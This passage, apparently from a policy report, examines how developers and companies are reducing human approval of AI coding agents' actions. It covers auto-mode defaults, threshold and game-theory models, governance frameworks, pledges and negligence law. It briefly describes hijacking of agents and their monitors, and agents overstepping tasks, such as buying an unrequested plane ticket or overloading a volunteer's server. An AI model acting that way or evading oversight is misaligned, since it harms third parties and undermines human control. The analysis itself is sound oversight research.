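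In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI report similar habits among their coworkers. A sizable minority of internal users let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside its sandbox, and one person had permanently allowed a command that launches another Codex run with its protections off. People at an AI company presumably know the risks better than most, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation.

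### Is it a norm yet?

A settings file records what a developer did, but not what she expected of her colleagues. The data therefore show that the practice is common, but not that it is a norm. Habit alone could explain most of it, since approval prompts are tedious and anyone can switch them off without telling anyone.

Bicchieri's test requires different evidence. Researchers could ask developers how many of their colleagues they think bypass prompts, and how many they think would disapprove of them for bypassing prompts or for refusing to. They could then tell some developers the true figures and see whether they changed their settings. Developers acting from habit would mostly keep the settings they had.

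*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) contains hints of norms. It is a set of customer stories from Anthropic about three companies that use Claude Code's auto mode. Before auto mode existed, engineers at Nuro hated approving prompts, but the company considered skipping permission checks entirely too dangerous to allow. That view is a normative expectation, and if many companies share it while a quarter of sessions skip the checks, there may already be a norm against skipping them that people often break.

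Two of the engineers keep a human check on messages to other people. Kai Zhou of Nuro uses auto mode for all his own coding, but when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he reads the review before it goes out. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, configured auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails. "I personally don't like Claude to just act on my behalf" with other people, he said.

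Magnussen would presumably keep his personal preference whatever his colleagues did, so it is not yet a norm in Bicchieri's sense. It could become one if people started to take offence at messages that nobody had read before sending. Such a norm seems more likely to form than one of reading every command, because recipients may notice a careless message, whereas nobody else sees a developer approve a command without reading it. However, Anthropic chose these customers, so their habits may not be typical.

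### How one default changed

Anthropic's introduction of auto mode shows how a habit can become the starting point for people who never had it.

| Date in 2026 | Change in Anthropic's products | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Before 24 March | Claude Code asks before every file write and shell command | A user who wants fewer prompts |
| 24 March | Auto mode becomes available as a preview on Team plans | An administrator, then the user who wants it |
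| 10 July | Auto mode becomes generally available | A user who wants it |
| 14 August | New Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans start in auto mode | A user who wants prompts back |
| By early October | Terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode on every plan | A user or administrator who objects |
| From late October | Auto mode becomes the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans | A user who wants prompts back |

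Anthropic's March announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), called the old setting "a safe default" but noted that it stopped people from starting a large task and walking away. It presented auto mode as a middle path between that setting and bypassing every check, as some developers were already doing. Administrators had to approve the feature before anyone could use it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. In June, Anthropic's *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* (2026) announced auto mode for customers using Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud.

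By August, Anthropic was arguing, based on the tests discussed earlier, that the gate was safer than the prompts. On 7 August it stopped charging customers on the affected plans for the gate's extra computing. A week later, less than five months after the preview, it made auto mode the default. *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (Vonk, 2026) describes the change from the perspective of a developer who had moved all his work into auto mode by June. He had chosen it knowing what it did, but "a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it".

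The switch affected users differently depending on their settings. Those who had saved a different default kept it, even if it bypassed every check, though Anthropic might ask them once whether they wanted to change. Users who had never opened the settings lost most of their permission prompts. Some users gained a check, because auto mode sets aside rules broad enough to allow any Python command, and they had written such rules and now started in auto mode. Whether the switch made use safer overall depends partly on how many people were in each group, which Anthropic did not disclose in its announcement.

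Anthropic initially left auto mode optional for Enterprise customers, to give their administrators time to review it. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it is the starting mode for Claude Code sessions in the terminal and VS Code on every plan from version 2.1.283, which the company had released by 3 October. In a notice about the wider rollout across Claude apps, added to its August announcement on 22 October, Anthropic promises to email Enterprise administrators before auto mode becomes the default for their organisations. A company that would have kept its prompts in March by doing nothing now gets the automated gate in those Claude Code sessions unless an administrator switches it off.

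Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, are an exception and start in Manual mode. So do scripted runs in recent versions, which would include the nightly agent if a company launched it from a script. But since 4 November, Anthropic's setup assistant for agents that customers build has given those agents' built-in tools an automated check by default, according to Anthropic's list of changes.

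The new default, auto mode, also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's request explicitly depends on one. In the February study, Anthropic described these pauses as an important form of oversight, and on complex tasks Claude paused to ask more often than people interrupted it. Working with fewer pauses makes long runs possible, but it also makes Claude more likely to guess what a vague instruction means.

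OpenAI followed a similar path but has not gone as far. Until April 2026, Codex users chose between a default mode that asked before an action left the sandbox and a Full Access mode with no enforced limits. OpenAI then added its automated reviewer. Within weeks, sessions using the reviewer accounted for most of the tokens (units of text the model processes) that OpenAI staff used in Codex's desktop app. That figure overstates the share of staff who had switched, because long unattended runs use more tokens than short supervised ones.

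The industry has moved away from having a person approve every action but has not settled on one replacement. In OpenAI's documentation from May, the human user was still the default reviewer, and *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), an independent developer's blog post, describes Codex as still asking for approval by default at the end of August. In an illustrative snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, however, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Codex's default relies on the sandbox for most actions and on the user to review the rest. Amazon instead advises Kiro users to begin with narrow access and widen it.

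### Defaults and imitation

A default spreads a practice partly because changing it takes effort and partly because people take it as advice from someone who knows the product. It also shapes newcomers' habits. Developers who learned Claude Code in 2025 had to approve commands until they chose to stop. Someone who installs it now may never form the habit of reading commands, or know that others once did. There are many newcomers. Anthropic reports that the share of projects with signs of coding agents on GitHub, a code-sharing site, has more than doubled since late 2025.

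Companies also copy each other. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell ask why organisations in the same field become so alike, even when the changes do not make them more efficient. One cause they identify is that managers who don't know what works tend to copy organisations that seem successful or legitimate. Two others are pressure from organisations that a firm depends on, and professionals who carry what they learned in training from one employer to the next.

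The account of imitation fits unattended agents well, because hardly any company knows how likely its own agents are to take a harmful action on a given night, but it can easily find out what admired companies do. A manager who reads about Nuro's overnight agents learns what a respected firm does, but not how many other firms tried the same thing and had trouble. The manager also depends on the vendor, so a new default from the vendor combines imitation with pressure.

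### Ten developers and their thresholds

Imitation can make a group's behaviour a poor guide to what its members think. Mark Granovetter showed this with a simple model in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before she will.

Suppose ten developers will each leave agents unattended once a certain number of the others do, and each has a different threshold, from 0 to 9. The developer with threshold 0 starts alone. The developer with threshold 1 sees this and joins, then the developer with threshold 2 sees two people doing it and joins, and so on until all ten leave their agents unattended.

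If the developer with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first developer would still start alone, but nobody would join after seeing only one person, so adoption would stop at one. The average threshold would rise only from 4.5 to 4.6. A visitor would find every developer running agents unattended in the first group and one in ten in the second, and might conclude that the groups had opposite opinions, even though only one developer's threshold differs, and only by one.

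A default can start a cascade that would otherwise fail. Suppose that in the second group the developer with threshold 9 never checks her settings, and the vendor switches her to unattended operation. There are now two adopters, so both developers with threshold 2 adopt as well. With four adopters, the developers with thresholds 3 and 4 join, then those with 5 and 6, then those with 7 and 8, until all ten have adopted. If the vendor restored the old default and she reverted with it, the other nine would continue, because each would still see eight other adopters and none of their thresholds is above 8.

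Adoption can also collapse if people stop when too few others remain. In the first group, suppose an accident convinces the developer with threshold 5 to supervise her agents for good. The developers with thresholds 9, 8, 7 and 6 then give up unsupervised deployment one after another, leaving five who still practice it. A practice that looks universal can therefore be fragile, depending on who gives it up.

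The model assumes that developers can see what others do, but permission settings are mostly private. Developers therefore respond to what they believe others do, and vendors' announcements help form those beliefs. A developer who reads that 62% of users have bypassed checks or clicked "don't ask again" may feel less odd about doing the same, so publishing the figure could raise it. Nobody has measured real developers' thresholds, so the model explains how small differences can matter but doesn't predict what any actual group will do.

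### When the first firm to drop supervision gains

Competition can push firms in the same direction even if their managers never imitate anyone. Suppose two firms sell similar software and each earns $10 million a year while both supervise their agents. A firm that drops supervision saves $1 million in engineers' time but expects to lose $3 million more from its agents' mistakes. If its rival still supervises, the unsupervised firm also releases features sooner and takes $4 million of the rival's business. All these amounts are invented. The table gives each firm's earnings in millions of dollars, with firm A's first.

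| | B supervises | B drops supervision |
|---|---|---|
| A supervises | 10, 10 | 6, 12 |
| A drops supervision | 12, 6 | 8, 8 |

If firm B supervises its agents, firm A earns 12 by dropping supervision and 10 by keeping it. If B drops supervision, A earns 8 by dropping it too and 6 by keeping it. A earns more by dropping supervision in both cases, and B faces the same choice. Both firms therefore drop it and earn 8 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

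Let *s* be the saving, *t* the business taken from a rival that still supervises, and *h* the extra expected losses that a firm bears without supervision. Each firm gains by dropping supervision, whatever its rival does, if *h* is less than *s* + *t*. Both end up worse off than when they started if *h* is greater than *s*. The firms are therefore trapped when

*s* < *h* < *s* + *t*

With these numbers, the trap exists when *h* is between $1 million and $5 million. Below $1 million, both firms gain by giving up supervision, because it costs more than the harm it prevents. This may be true of prompts that people approve without reading, and competition would then remove a step that protects nobody. Above $5 million, each firm keeps supervising without any rule or agreement. Competition can therefore be useful or harmful, depending on how well the supervision works.

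Losses to outsiders affect a firm's decision about supervision only if the firm has to pay for them. Suppose the agents' mistakes also cost other people $3 million. If the firm pays nothing, *h* stays at $3 million and both firms drop supervision. If it pays in full, *h* becomes $6 million and both firms keep supervision. Making firms pay can therefore support a norm of supervision as well as compensate people like the volunteer with the broken server.

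Two firms that expect to compete for years could also each agree to supervise their agents as long as the other does. That works only if each can tell what the other is doing, and a firm can rarely inspect a rival's permission settings. A manager may drop supervision because she suspects her rival already has.

The least certain quantity is *t*, because finishing more code changes does not necessarily win customers. But vendors clearly think fewer interruptions help sell their agents. Vorwerck advertises that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, and Trębacz and colleagues report that automated review makes Codex stop for human approval about 200 times less often.

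### Can a trade without licences enforce a norm?

A doctor or an airline pilot who ignores the standards of the profession can lose the licence they need to work. Most software developers work without a licence. NCEES, the American organisation that prepares licensing exams for engineers, dropped its software engineering exam after April 2019, when only 81 people had taken it in the first five sittings. Associations such as the Association for Computing Machinery publish codes of ethics and can expel members, but expelled members can keep working as developers.

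Many people who run coding agents are not software developers. Anthropic has studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, partly to find out whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work. Garner Health gave Claude Code to all 550 of its employees. Computer science courses could teach students never to give an unattended agent both customer records and open internet access, but that lesson would not reach a salesperson who automates part of her job.

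Employers can fill some of the gap, because they control both the agents' settings and their employees' jobs. In *Running Codex safely*, OpenAI describes centrally managed settings for its staff's use of Codex. They block a text-sharing site and automatically allow connections to a short list of approved domains. These settings apply regardless of what employees expect of one another, so they aren't norms. But they may help create one, because people who have always worked within limits may come to think that careful engineers should.

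A developer can rely less on her employer's standards when the pressure to drop supervision comes from the employer. A licensed structural engineer who refuses to approve an unsafe design can tell her manager that signing it would put her licence at risk. A developer whose company wants to cancel the morning review of the code an agent writes overnight has no similar protection. She can object or resign, but the company can usually replace her with someone who will agree. Having only her employer's standards to appeal to is probably the greatest disadvantage of having no licence.

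A licensing board would need years to agree on rules for unattended agents, while Anthropic went from preview to default in under five months. A rule written in 2025 might well have required people to approve every command, which later evidence suggests protects people poorly.

Developers enforce some norms without a licence, mainly where they can see each other's work. The volunteer who rejected an agent's code could do so because he controlled what went into his project. A team can similarly refuse changes that nobody has reviewed. Norms about what an agent may read or which servers it may contact are harder to enforce this way, because a colleague who reads the finished code cannot see whether someone gave the agent too much access.

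## Written standards and company pledges

A standard is a written statement of required or recommended practice. A norm can be unwritten, such as a team's shared expectation that nobody merges an agent's code unread. A standard has an author, who can revise it, and a scope, which defines whose agents it covers. A useful standard also has a test of compliance, so that two people who inspect the same company will agree on whether it complies. Some standards include a penalty for noncompliance.

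For the company with the nightly code agent, "be careful about what the agent merges" is advice, while "No agent's change enters the main branch until a named engineer has approved it" is a rule that the company can check against the repository's records and enforce by blocking the merge. Those records still can't show whether the engineer read the change. Most published texts on agents fall between advice and a rule of this kind. They have an author and a scope, but it would be hard to prove that a company had broken them.

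### OpenAI's seven practices

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published in 2023, was an early attempt at written standards, made when agents could do far less than they can now. In a hypothetical case from the paper, a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have built a more reliable model, the firm that runs the assistant could have required approval for purchases, the user could have made the purchases herself, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent. Each of them can blame the others. If they had agreed beforehand on what each should do, they could tell who fell short.

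The paper proposes seven practices as material for such an agreement.

| Practice | What it involves | Where a person comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Testing suitability | Trying the agent on its task in conditions close to real use | Approves high-stakes actions while the tests remain weak |
| Limiting actions and requiring approval | Blocking some actions outright and holding others for a yes | Approves before the action runs |
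| Setting default behaviour | Choosing the least disruptive action; asking when the goal is unclear | Answers the agent's questions |
| Making activity legible | Showing the agent's reasoning and a ledger of its actions | Reads the record, during the run or later |
| Automatic monitoring | Having a second AI system review the agent's reasoning and actions | Not needed at each step |
| Attributability | Giving the agent an identifier that leads back to its user | Answers for harm afterwards |
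| Interruptibility | Making sure the agent can shut down and leave things in order | Can stop the agent at any time |

Only the practice of limiting actions requires a human approver, though testing suitability uses one as a fallback. The practices on default behaviour and interruptibility assume only that the user can be reached, but the nightly agent's user can't be reached at three in the morning.

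To prevent accidents when an agent runs for longer than anyone intended, the paper suggests that the firm operating it can make it "time out" until a person reviews and reauthorises it. A two-hour limit would leave the nightly agent idle from late evening until the engineer arrived, while a twelve-hour limit would never take effect. Shavit and colleagues don't suggest a duration. They list as an open question how the need for approval should depend on a model's measured reliability, which is what a company most needs to know when deciding whether to drop its morning review.

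The advice on interruption is more concrete. If someone shuts down an agent after it has sent two of five meeting invitations, the agent should already have prepared a message telling those two people that the meeting may not happen. The nightly agent could follow the same principle by keeping each bug fix on its own branch, so the engineer can discard a half-finished fix without losing the others.

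The paper is less helpful to the volunteer with the broken server. It suggests that third parties could demand an agent's identifier before high-stakes interactions, such as those involving private data or payments. A single request for a page of documentation is not high-stakes, but many thousands of them are. The paper also lists how an outsider could tell a user that her agent is causing harm as a challenge, but offers no solution.

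Some of the warnings from Shavit and colleagues still hold. They doubted that existing sandboxes could contain highly capable agents, and they pointed out that hostile text that hijacks an agent may also hijack the system monitoring it. They also wrote that a monitor built on the same model might double the computing bill, which would tempt competing firms to cut monitoring. OpenAI now puts the extra cost at about 20%, which weakens that temptation but doesn't remove it.

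### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, has gone into much more detail. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) addresses any organisation that deploys agents, whether it builds or buys them. IMDA released the framework in January and expanded it in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

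IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent becomes impractical at scale. It recommends human approval at chosen checkpoints instead, and gives four kinds of action that could need one:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, making payments or sending messages
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's job
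- anything the user has asked to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount

Under this list, an agent can fix bugs on a separate branch without approval, but it needs approval to edit live customer records and to send each email, since emails can't be recalled. The May version adds that the system should deny an action by default if human supervisors are unreachable. Claude Code already refuses calls that need approval in unattended runs, unless the deployer has arranged otherwise. A company that followed both recommendations could leave its agent unsupervised all night, and any action on the list would wait until morning.

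The framework also gives useful guidance on access. IMDA gives the example of a coding assistant that may not need a web search tool if it already has curated, up-to-date documentation. The same restriction would have kept the nightly agent off the volunteer's site altogether. The harms that IMDA tells organisations to consider include overwhelming outside systems with requests.

To check that approval remains effective, IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to decide. Both measures are ambiguous. A very low rejection rate may mean that reviewers are careless or that the agent proposes few bad actions, and a reviewer who takes two minutes may be reading closely or may be distracted. A company would get a much clearer answer by planting fake bad actions among the agent's proposals and checking whether reviewers reject them.

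The case studies in the May version show companies turning these recommendations into rules. Dayos replaced its own system for handling IT requests with Hero, the agent platform it sells. The company first scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
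|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the request with the employee who made it; a reviewer samples the records every two weeks |
| 2 | 30% | Diagnosing failed connections between systems | Diagnose and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Changes to live products, security settings and permissions | Nothing |

Under this scheme the nightly agent could never put its own code into the product, however good its tests. That is stricter than many companies would accept. But the lowest tier may be too lenient. Dayos treats every action in it as reversible. An administrator can withdraw access that the agent granted to an employee by mistake, but she can't undo the disclosure of anything he has already read. Because the audit happens only every two weeks and covers only a sample, he might have access for a long time before anyone notices.

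Details can undermine a sensible permission scheme, as in Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy. The agent can read files without approval but needs permission to edit them. Permission to edit expires at the end of the session, but permission to run a shell command can last permanently for a project. This seems backwards, because a shell command can do far more damage than an edit. Tencent partly compensates by requiring fresh approval for commands that look suspicious, even if the user has allowed similar ones before. CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands in plain language, and Yan's experiment gives some support for doing so.

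IMDA's guidance on when to relax supervision recommends gradual rollout and describes how GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital public services, introduced coding agents. In the first phase, which began in October 2025, only GovTech employees could use the agents, on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. A later phase extends them to other government agencies and then to contractors. GovTech also let users choose sandboxes in which agents can run some commands without constant approval, partly to reduce the burden on the people approving them. Relying on a technical limit in place of some approvals is consistent with the evidence on permission prompts. The account doesn't give an error rate that the agents had to meet before the next phase.

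IMDA's framework leaves each organisation to decide whether its residual risk is tolerable. That is reasonable when the organisation would bear the harm itself, but it works poorly for the volunteer, because the company would be deciding how much risk to him it could tolerate.

IMDA's advice on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people control through chat apps, is similarly vague about time. IMDA advises against leaving it unsupervised "for extended periods". Eight hours overnight probably counts, but a company could plausibly argue otherwise.

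### Europe, the United States and private certification

The European Union's AI Act is binding law. Article 14 requires developers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These include systems for ranking job applicants and judging people's credit. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, halt it with a stop button or something similar, and stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much.

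Article 14 requires human oversight to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, but it does not require a person to approve each action. Its one strict rule of that sort applies to identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features, where generally two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as lifts.

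An agent that fixes ordinary software bugs is not on the list, so Article 14 would not apply to the nightly agent even after those dates. Article 14 would apply if the company used the same model to rank job applicants overnight. The Act sorts systems by what people use them for, but an agent with open internet access and a copy of the customer records can do serious damage even on a task that sounds harmless.

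American policy is at an earlier stage. The National Institute of Standards and Technology launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to develop standards, but the launch itself gave deployers none to follow. Guidance for US banks in April 2026 excludes agentic AI. The exclusion does not remove a bank's other duties, but a bank that runs an agent on payments gets no help from the guidance in deciding which payments a person should approve.

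Private certification can move faster. Under a standard such as AIUC-1, which covers AI agents, an outside auditor examines a company's controls, and a company that fails gets no certificate. Failing matters only if customers or insurers require a certificate. The certificate describes the agent and settings that the auditor examined, so if a company changes its model every month, some of the audit may no longer apply.

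### What the texts require of the nightly agent

Three of these texts make enough recommendations or rules about supervision to compare in detail.

| | Shavit and colleagues | IMDA | EU rules for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| When must a person approve? | Before actions too important to delegate, such as large irreversible payments | At checkpoints for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions | Not before each action, apart from the rule on remote identification |
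| What monitoring? | A second AI system, plus a ledger of actions | Logs, automatic alerts, regular audits | Logs, and people able to spot malfunctions |
| Who can stop the agent? | The user, with the operating firm or data centre as backup | The deploying organisation, by pausing or ending the run | The people assigned to oversee it |
| What evidence permits less supervision? | An open question | The organisation's judgement that residual risk is tolerable | None named; oversight must suit the risk |
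| Who checks? | Nobody named | The organisation itself | The developer, then national authorities |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing; these are proposals | No penalty under the framework; other law still applies | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

None of the three sets a failure rate below which a company may stop supervising, and with good reason. Under the statistical rule of three, proving a low rate would take so many nights without a failure that the developer would replace the model long before the company finished. IMDA recommends a review when the model changes and says an update may call for a full one.

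Limits on the size of the harm are much easier to put in numbers. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that sells data-protection technology, uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, its human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer, set at total base salary plus a declared margin. According to the company's account in IMDA's framework, the hardware blocks anything outside those limits, and the agent never receives salary or bank details. The company therefore knows the most it could lose in one run, even if it doesn't know how often the agent makes mistakes.

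The nightly agent could work under similar limits, such as no access to real customer records and at most 200 requests a night to any outside site. An engineer could test both limits in an afternoon by trying to break them. A standard could require every deployer to set and test such limits without deciding what each one should be.

### What makes a pledge hold

Companies can also promise each other to behave well without waiting for a regulator. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to have outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI matched the promise. On 29 September, AI companies joined a voluntary White House accord. The incidents that summer had made all of these companies more eager to be seen taking action.

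Such promises have to overcome the incentive faced by the two competing software firms described earlier, each of which gained by dropping supervision whatever the other did. Shavit and colleagues described almost the same trap in 2023, also using software companies and coding agents.

Suppose the two firms pledge to keep supervising. Breaking the pledge raises a firm's earnings from $10 million to $12 million in the first year. If *q* is the chance that someone discovers the breach and *c* is what discovery costs the firm, through lost customers or a contractual penalty, the pledge pays when

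*q* × *c* > $2 million

The cost of being caught has to exceed $20 million when the chance of discovery is 10%, but only $2.5 million when the chance is 80%. Better verification can therefore make up for weak penalties. This matters for a voluntary accord because a company that breaks its word mostly risks embarrassment.

Reciprocity can replace the penalty. Suppose that each firm will drop supervision for good once it discovers that the other has done so. The cheating firm earns 12 a year until its rival finds out after *k* years, and 8 a year from then on, compared with a steady 10 for keeping its word. Let *d* be the value today of a dollar next year. Adding up the discounted earnings on each side, keeping the pledge is worth more when

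*d*^*k* > 1/2

If it takes one year to discover a broken pledge, a firm will keep its pledge as long as it values a dollar received next year at more than 50 cents today. If discovery takes five years, the threshold rises to 87 cents. Most firms would easily meet the lower threshold, but a firm that expects the whole market to be settled within two or three years might not meet the higher one. Some AI companies talk as if they expect this.

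The amounts are invented, but the formulas show why an on-site evaluator could be worth more than another signature. She raises *q* and shortens *k*, but only if she can see the records that would reveal a breach and report it outside the company, and the company can't end her contract for doing so. Matching promises, like OpenAI's, also make it harder for either company to argue that its rival is free to cut corners.

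A pledge should be specific enough that people can tell when a company has broken it. A company that promises "appropriate human oversight" can cancel every review and claim that none was appropriate. A promise that no agent will have access to both live customer data and the open internet is easier to check, because a single log can be enough to identify a violation.

Evaluators at Anthropic or OpenAI would be well placed to check how the developer trains and tests a model, but they would not see the settings at a company that runs an agent every night and has not signed a pledge. Pledges among developers affect deployers mainly through the products, for instance if a developer promises to ship its agent with network access switched off.

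### Peer inspection after Three Mile Island

The American nuclear industry made a promise of this kind last. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the companies that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect one another's plants. The title of political scientist Joseph Rees's book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the fear that one more serious accident anywhere could end the industry, however well the other companies ran their reactors.

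INPO's inspection teams included experienced staff from other companies, who could recognize a badly run control room. The institute graded each plant and shared the grades with the companies' chief executives in front of their peers. It kept the reports from the public, which encouraged plants to be candid but left outsiders unable to judge whether the system worked.

Shared danger only partly explains INPO's success, though it is often given as the reason. A company that neglects its own reactor saves the same money whether or not an accident would also ruin other companies. The danger gives those companies a reason to inspect it and to pay for the inspections, but the careless company changes its behaviour only if it is inspected and faces some consequence for failing.

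Peer pressure sometimes failed. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the board of the plant's owner much harder, and the company's top managers left. Rees concludes that the industry's self-regulation depended on a regulator that could close a plant.

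As with the nuclear operators, a disaster caused by one AI company's agent would probably bring tighter rules for all of them. But AI companies compete much harder. Most American power companies in the 1980s had a regional monopoly, so a company that spent more on safety did not lose customers to one that spent less. In the earlier notation, *t*, the business taken from a rival that still supervises, was close to zero, and so was the range in which firms are trapped. The power companies could also show each other how they ran their plants without revealing much of commercial value. An AI company that let in a rival's engineers would be showing them its next product, which is a good reason to use outside evaluators instead of peers.

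There were also only about a hundred American reactors, and none could be hidden, whereas anyone with a laptop can start an unattended agent. Peer inspection could work for the few companies that train the most capable models, and perhaps for cloud providers, but not for everyone who uses the models.

### Early standards and the people who write them

Standards are easier to agree on before an industry's practices are settled. Once overnight runs have become common and companies have built their schedules around them, a rule requiring a morning review looks like an added burden. Standards also give small companies without a security team a ready-made checklist. An engineer can point to a written baseline when her manager wants to drop a precaution, which is very useful in a trade without licences. The baseline may also later matter in court.

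Critics usually object that early standards lock in early mistakes, and the obvious remedy is to revise them regularly. IMDA calls its framework a living document and issued a substantially longer version within four months. Shavit and colleagues expected that society might have to agree on new practices for each more capable class of systems. Voluntary guidance is easier to revise than a statute but also easier to ignore, and it is hard to audit compliance with a text that changes every few months.

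A more serious worry is that established companies will write the rules to suit themselves. They have the staff to attend the meetings and the operating experience that governments lack. In IMDA's case studies, companies describe their own arrangements, and several sell the products they describe. These companies have no obvious reason to volunteer examples in which their safeguards failed.

Rules can favour large companies even if nobody intends it. Suppose certification costs $100,000 a year. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company with $1 billion in revenue, but 10% for one with $1 million. Vendors may also prefer rules that require a control they already sell, or that put most of the responsibility on their customers.

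OpenAI's 2023 paper is a mixed case on this test. It makes the firm operating an agent, or the user, responsible for checking that the agent suits its task, rather than the model's developer. But it also suggests that operating firms could bear some responsibility for serious harm they could have stopped. OpenAI is itself such a firm, and would probably have left that out if it were writing purely in its own interest.

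The form of a rule affects small companies more than its strictness does. A ban on giving an unattended agent both real customer records and open internet access is strict, but a two-person company can comply in an hour by changing its settings. A rule that requires companies to document a risk assessment for every agent and have an auditor review it each quarter may prevent less harm, but only a company with a compliance department would find it easy to follow.

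## How courts treat common practice

Suppose the nightly code agent deletes a client's records from the live database, and the client sues for negligence. The company argues that most firms run their agents the same way. The client has to prove that the company owed it a duty to take reasonable care, that the company breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable firm would have, that the breach caused the loss, and that the law compensates that kind of loss. The company's argument concerns breach, because common practice, which courts call custom, may indicate what a reasonable firm would do.

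### Two tugs without working radios

The leading American case on custom also involves lost barges and an opinion by Learned Hand, written fifteen years before his formula for weighing precautions. Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper, 60 F.2d 737 (2d Cir. 1932)* reproduces the opinion.

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were taking coal from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York, each with three barges in tow. Around midnight on the 8th they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered, but the weather was fair and they went on. By noon the next day a gale was blowing. The last barge in each tow leaked, its pumps failed, and it sank after the crew had left.

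The weather bureau broadcast forecasts by radio at 10 a.m. and 10 p.m. On 8 March the morning forecast mentioned only increasing winds, but it helped persuade the masters of other tows to wait behind the breakwater. The evening forecast predicted that the winds would become "fresh to strong". The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* received neither forecast because their radios were out of order. The master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have taken shelter if he had received a report like the evening one. Hand also relied on the masters who did take shelter, treating them as impartial experts who had faced the same choice.

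The broken radios belonged to the tugs' masters. The owner of the tugs had neither supplied them nor checked that they worked, so the court had to decide whether the owner could defend itself by showing that the trade had not yet generally adopted radios. Hand wrote that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, "but strictly it is never its measure". A whole trade may be too slow to take up a new device. Courts therefore ultimately decide what care requires, and some precautions are so important that nobody is excused for omitting them just because everyone does. A radio was cheap and reasonably reliable. A tug pulling half a mile of heavy barges could not manoeuvre well in a storm, and it had no other way of getting such a warning.

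Hand did not need to go that far to decide the case. He found "no custom at all", because one company supplied its tugs with radios and the rest relied on their crews for them. Since some owners had thought radios necessary, the court could agree with them. The trial judge, Coxe (1931), had also ruled against the tugs in *The T.J. Hooper, 53 F.2d 107 (S.D.N.Y. 1931)*, but he read the evidence differently. According to CaseBriefsCo's *The T.J. Hooper*, he found that the use of radio was almost a universal practice. On that view, the owner had fallen behind its trade, and no court had to fault the whole trade.

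Both judges could have been right if most tugs carried a radio but few owners had supplied one. Whether a custom exists can depend on how someone describes the practice, and the same difficulty would come up with agents.

Hand found that the barges were also unfit for the voyage, so each tug owed only half the damages for the loss of its barge. The ruling was strictly about seaworthiness, the maritime requirement that a vessel be fit for its work, but courts have since applied its reasoning to negligence of every kind.

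### Custom as some evidence of care

American courts generally treat custom as evidence of reasonable care, which either side can use, but not as conclusive proof. In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), a tenant injured by a glass shower door relied on the widespread use of shatterproof glass. New York's highest court held that a jury could consider that practice, but that the practice did not by itself define reasonable care.

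Judges are reluctant to find a whole trade careless. In a 1996 boat-building case, which Go Syfert lists among later decisions, a federal appeals court held that a court needs good reason to find that a trade has lagged. A defendant who followed custom therefore has a real advantage but can still lose.

Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, studied how courts apply the rule to technology. They searched Westlaw, a legal database, for phrases such as "industry standard" near "liability", then read the results to find decisions that actually discussed the point. This left 107 cases, involving products such as ladders and bicycle helmets. They counted customs and companies' internal policies as standards, along with published standards and regulations. Their main finding is that compliance with a standard is almost never conclusive, and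 that noncompliance is rarely enough by itself to make a defendant liable.

Noncompliance with a standard may not be enough, partly because the standard can be meant for someone else. For example, American workplace safety rules bind employers, so some courts have refused to let experts use them against a machine's manufacturer.

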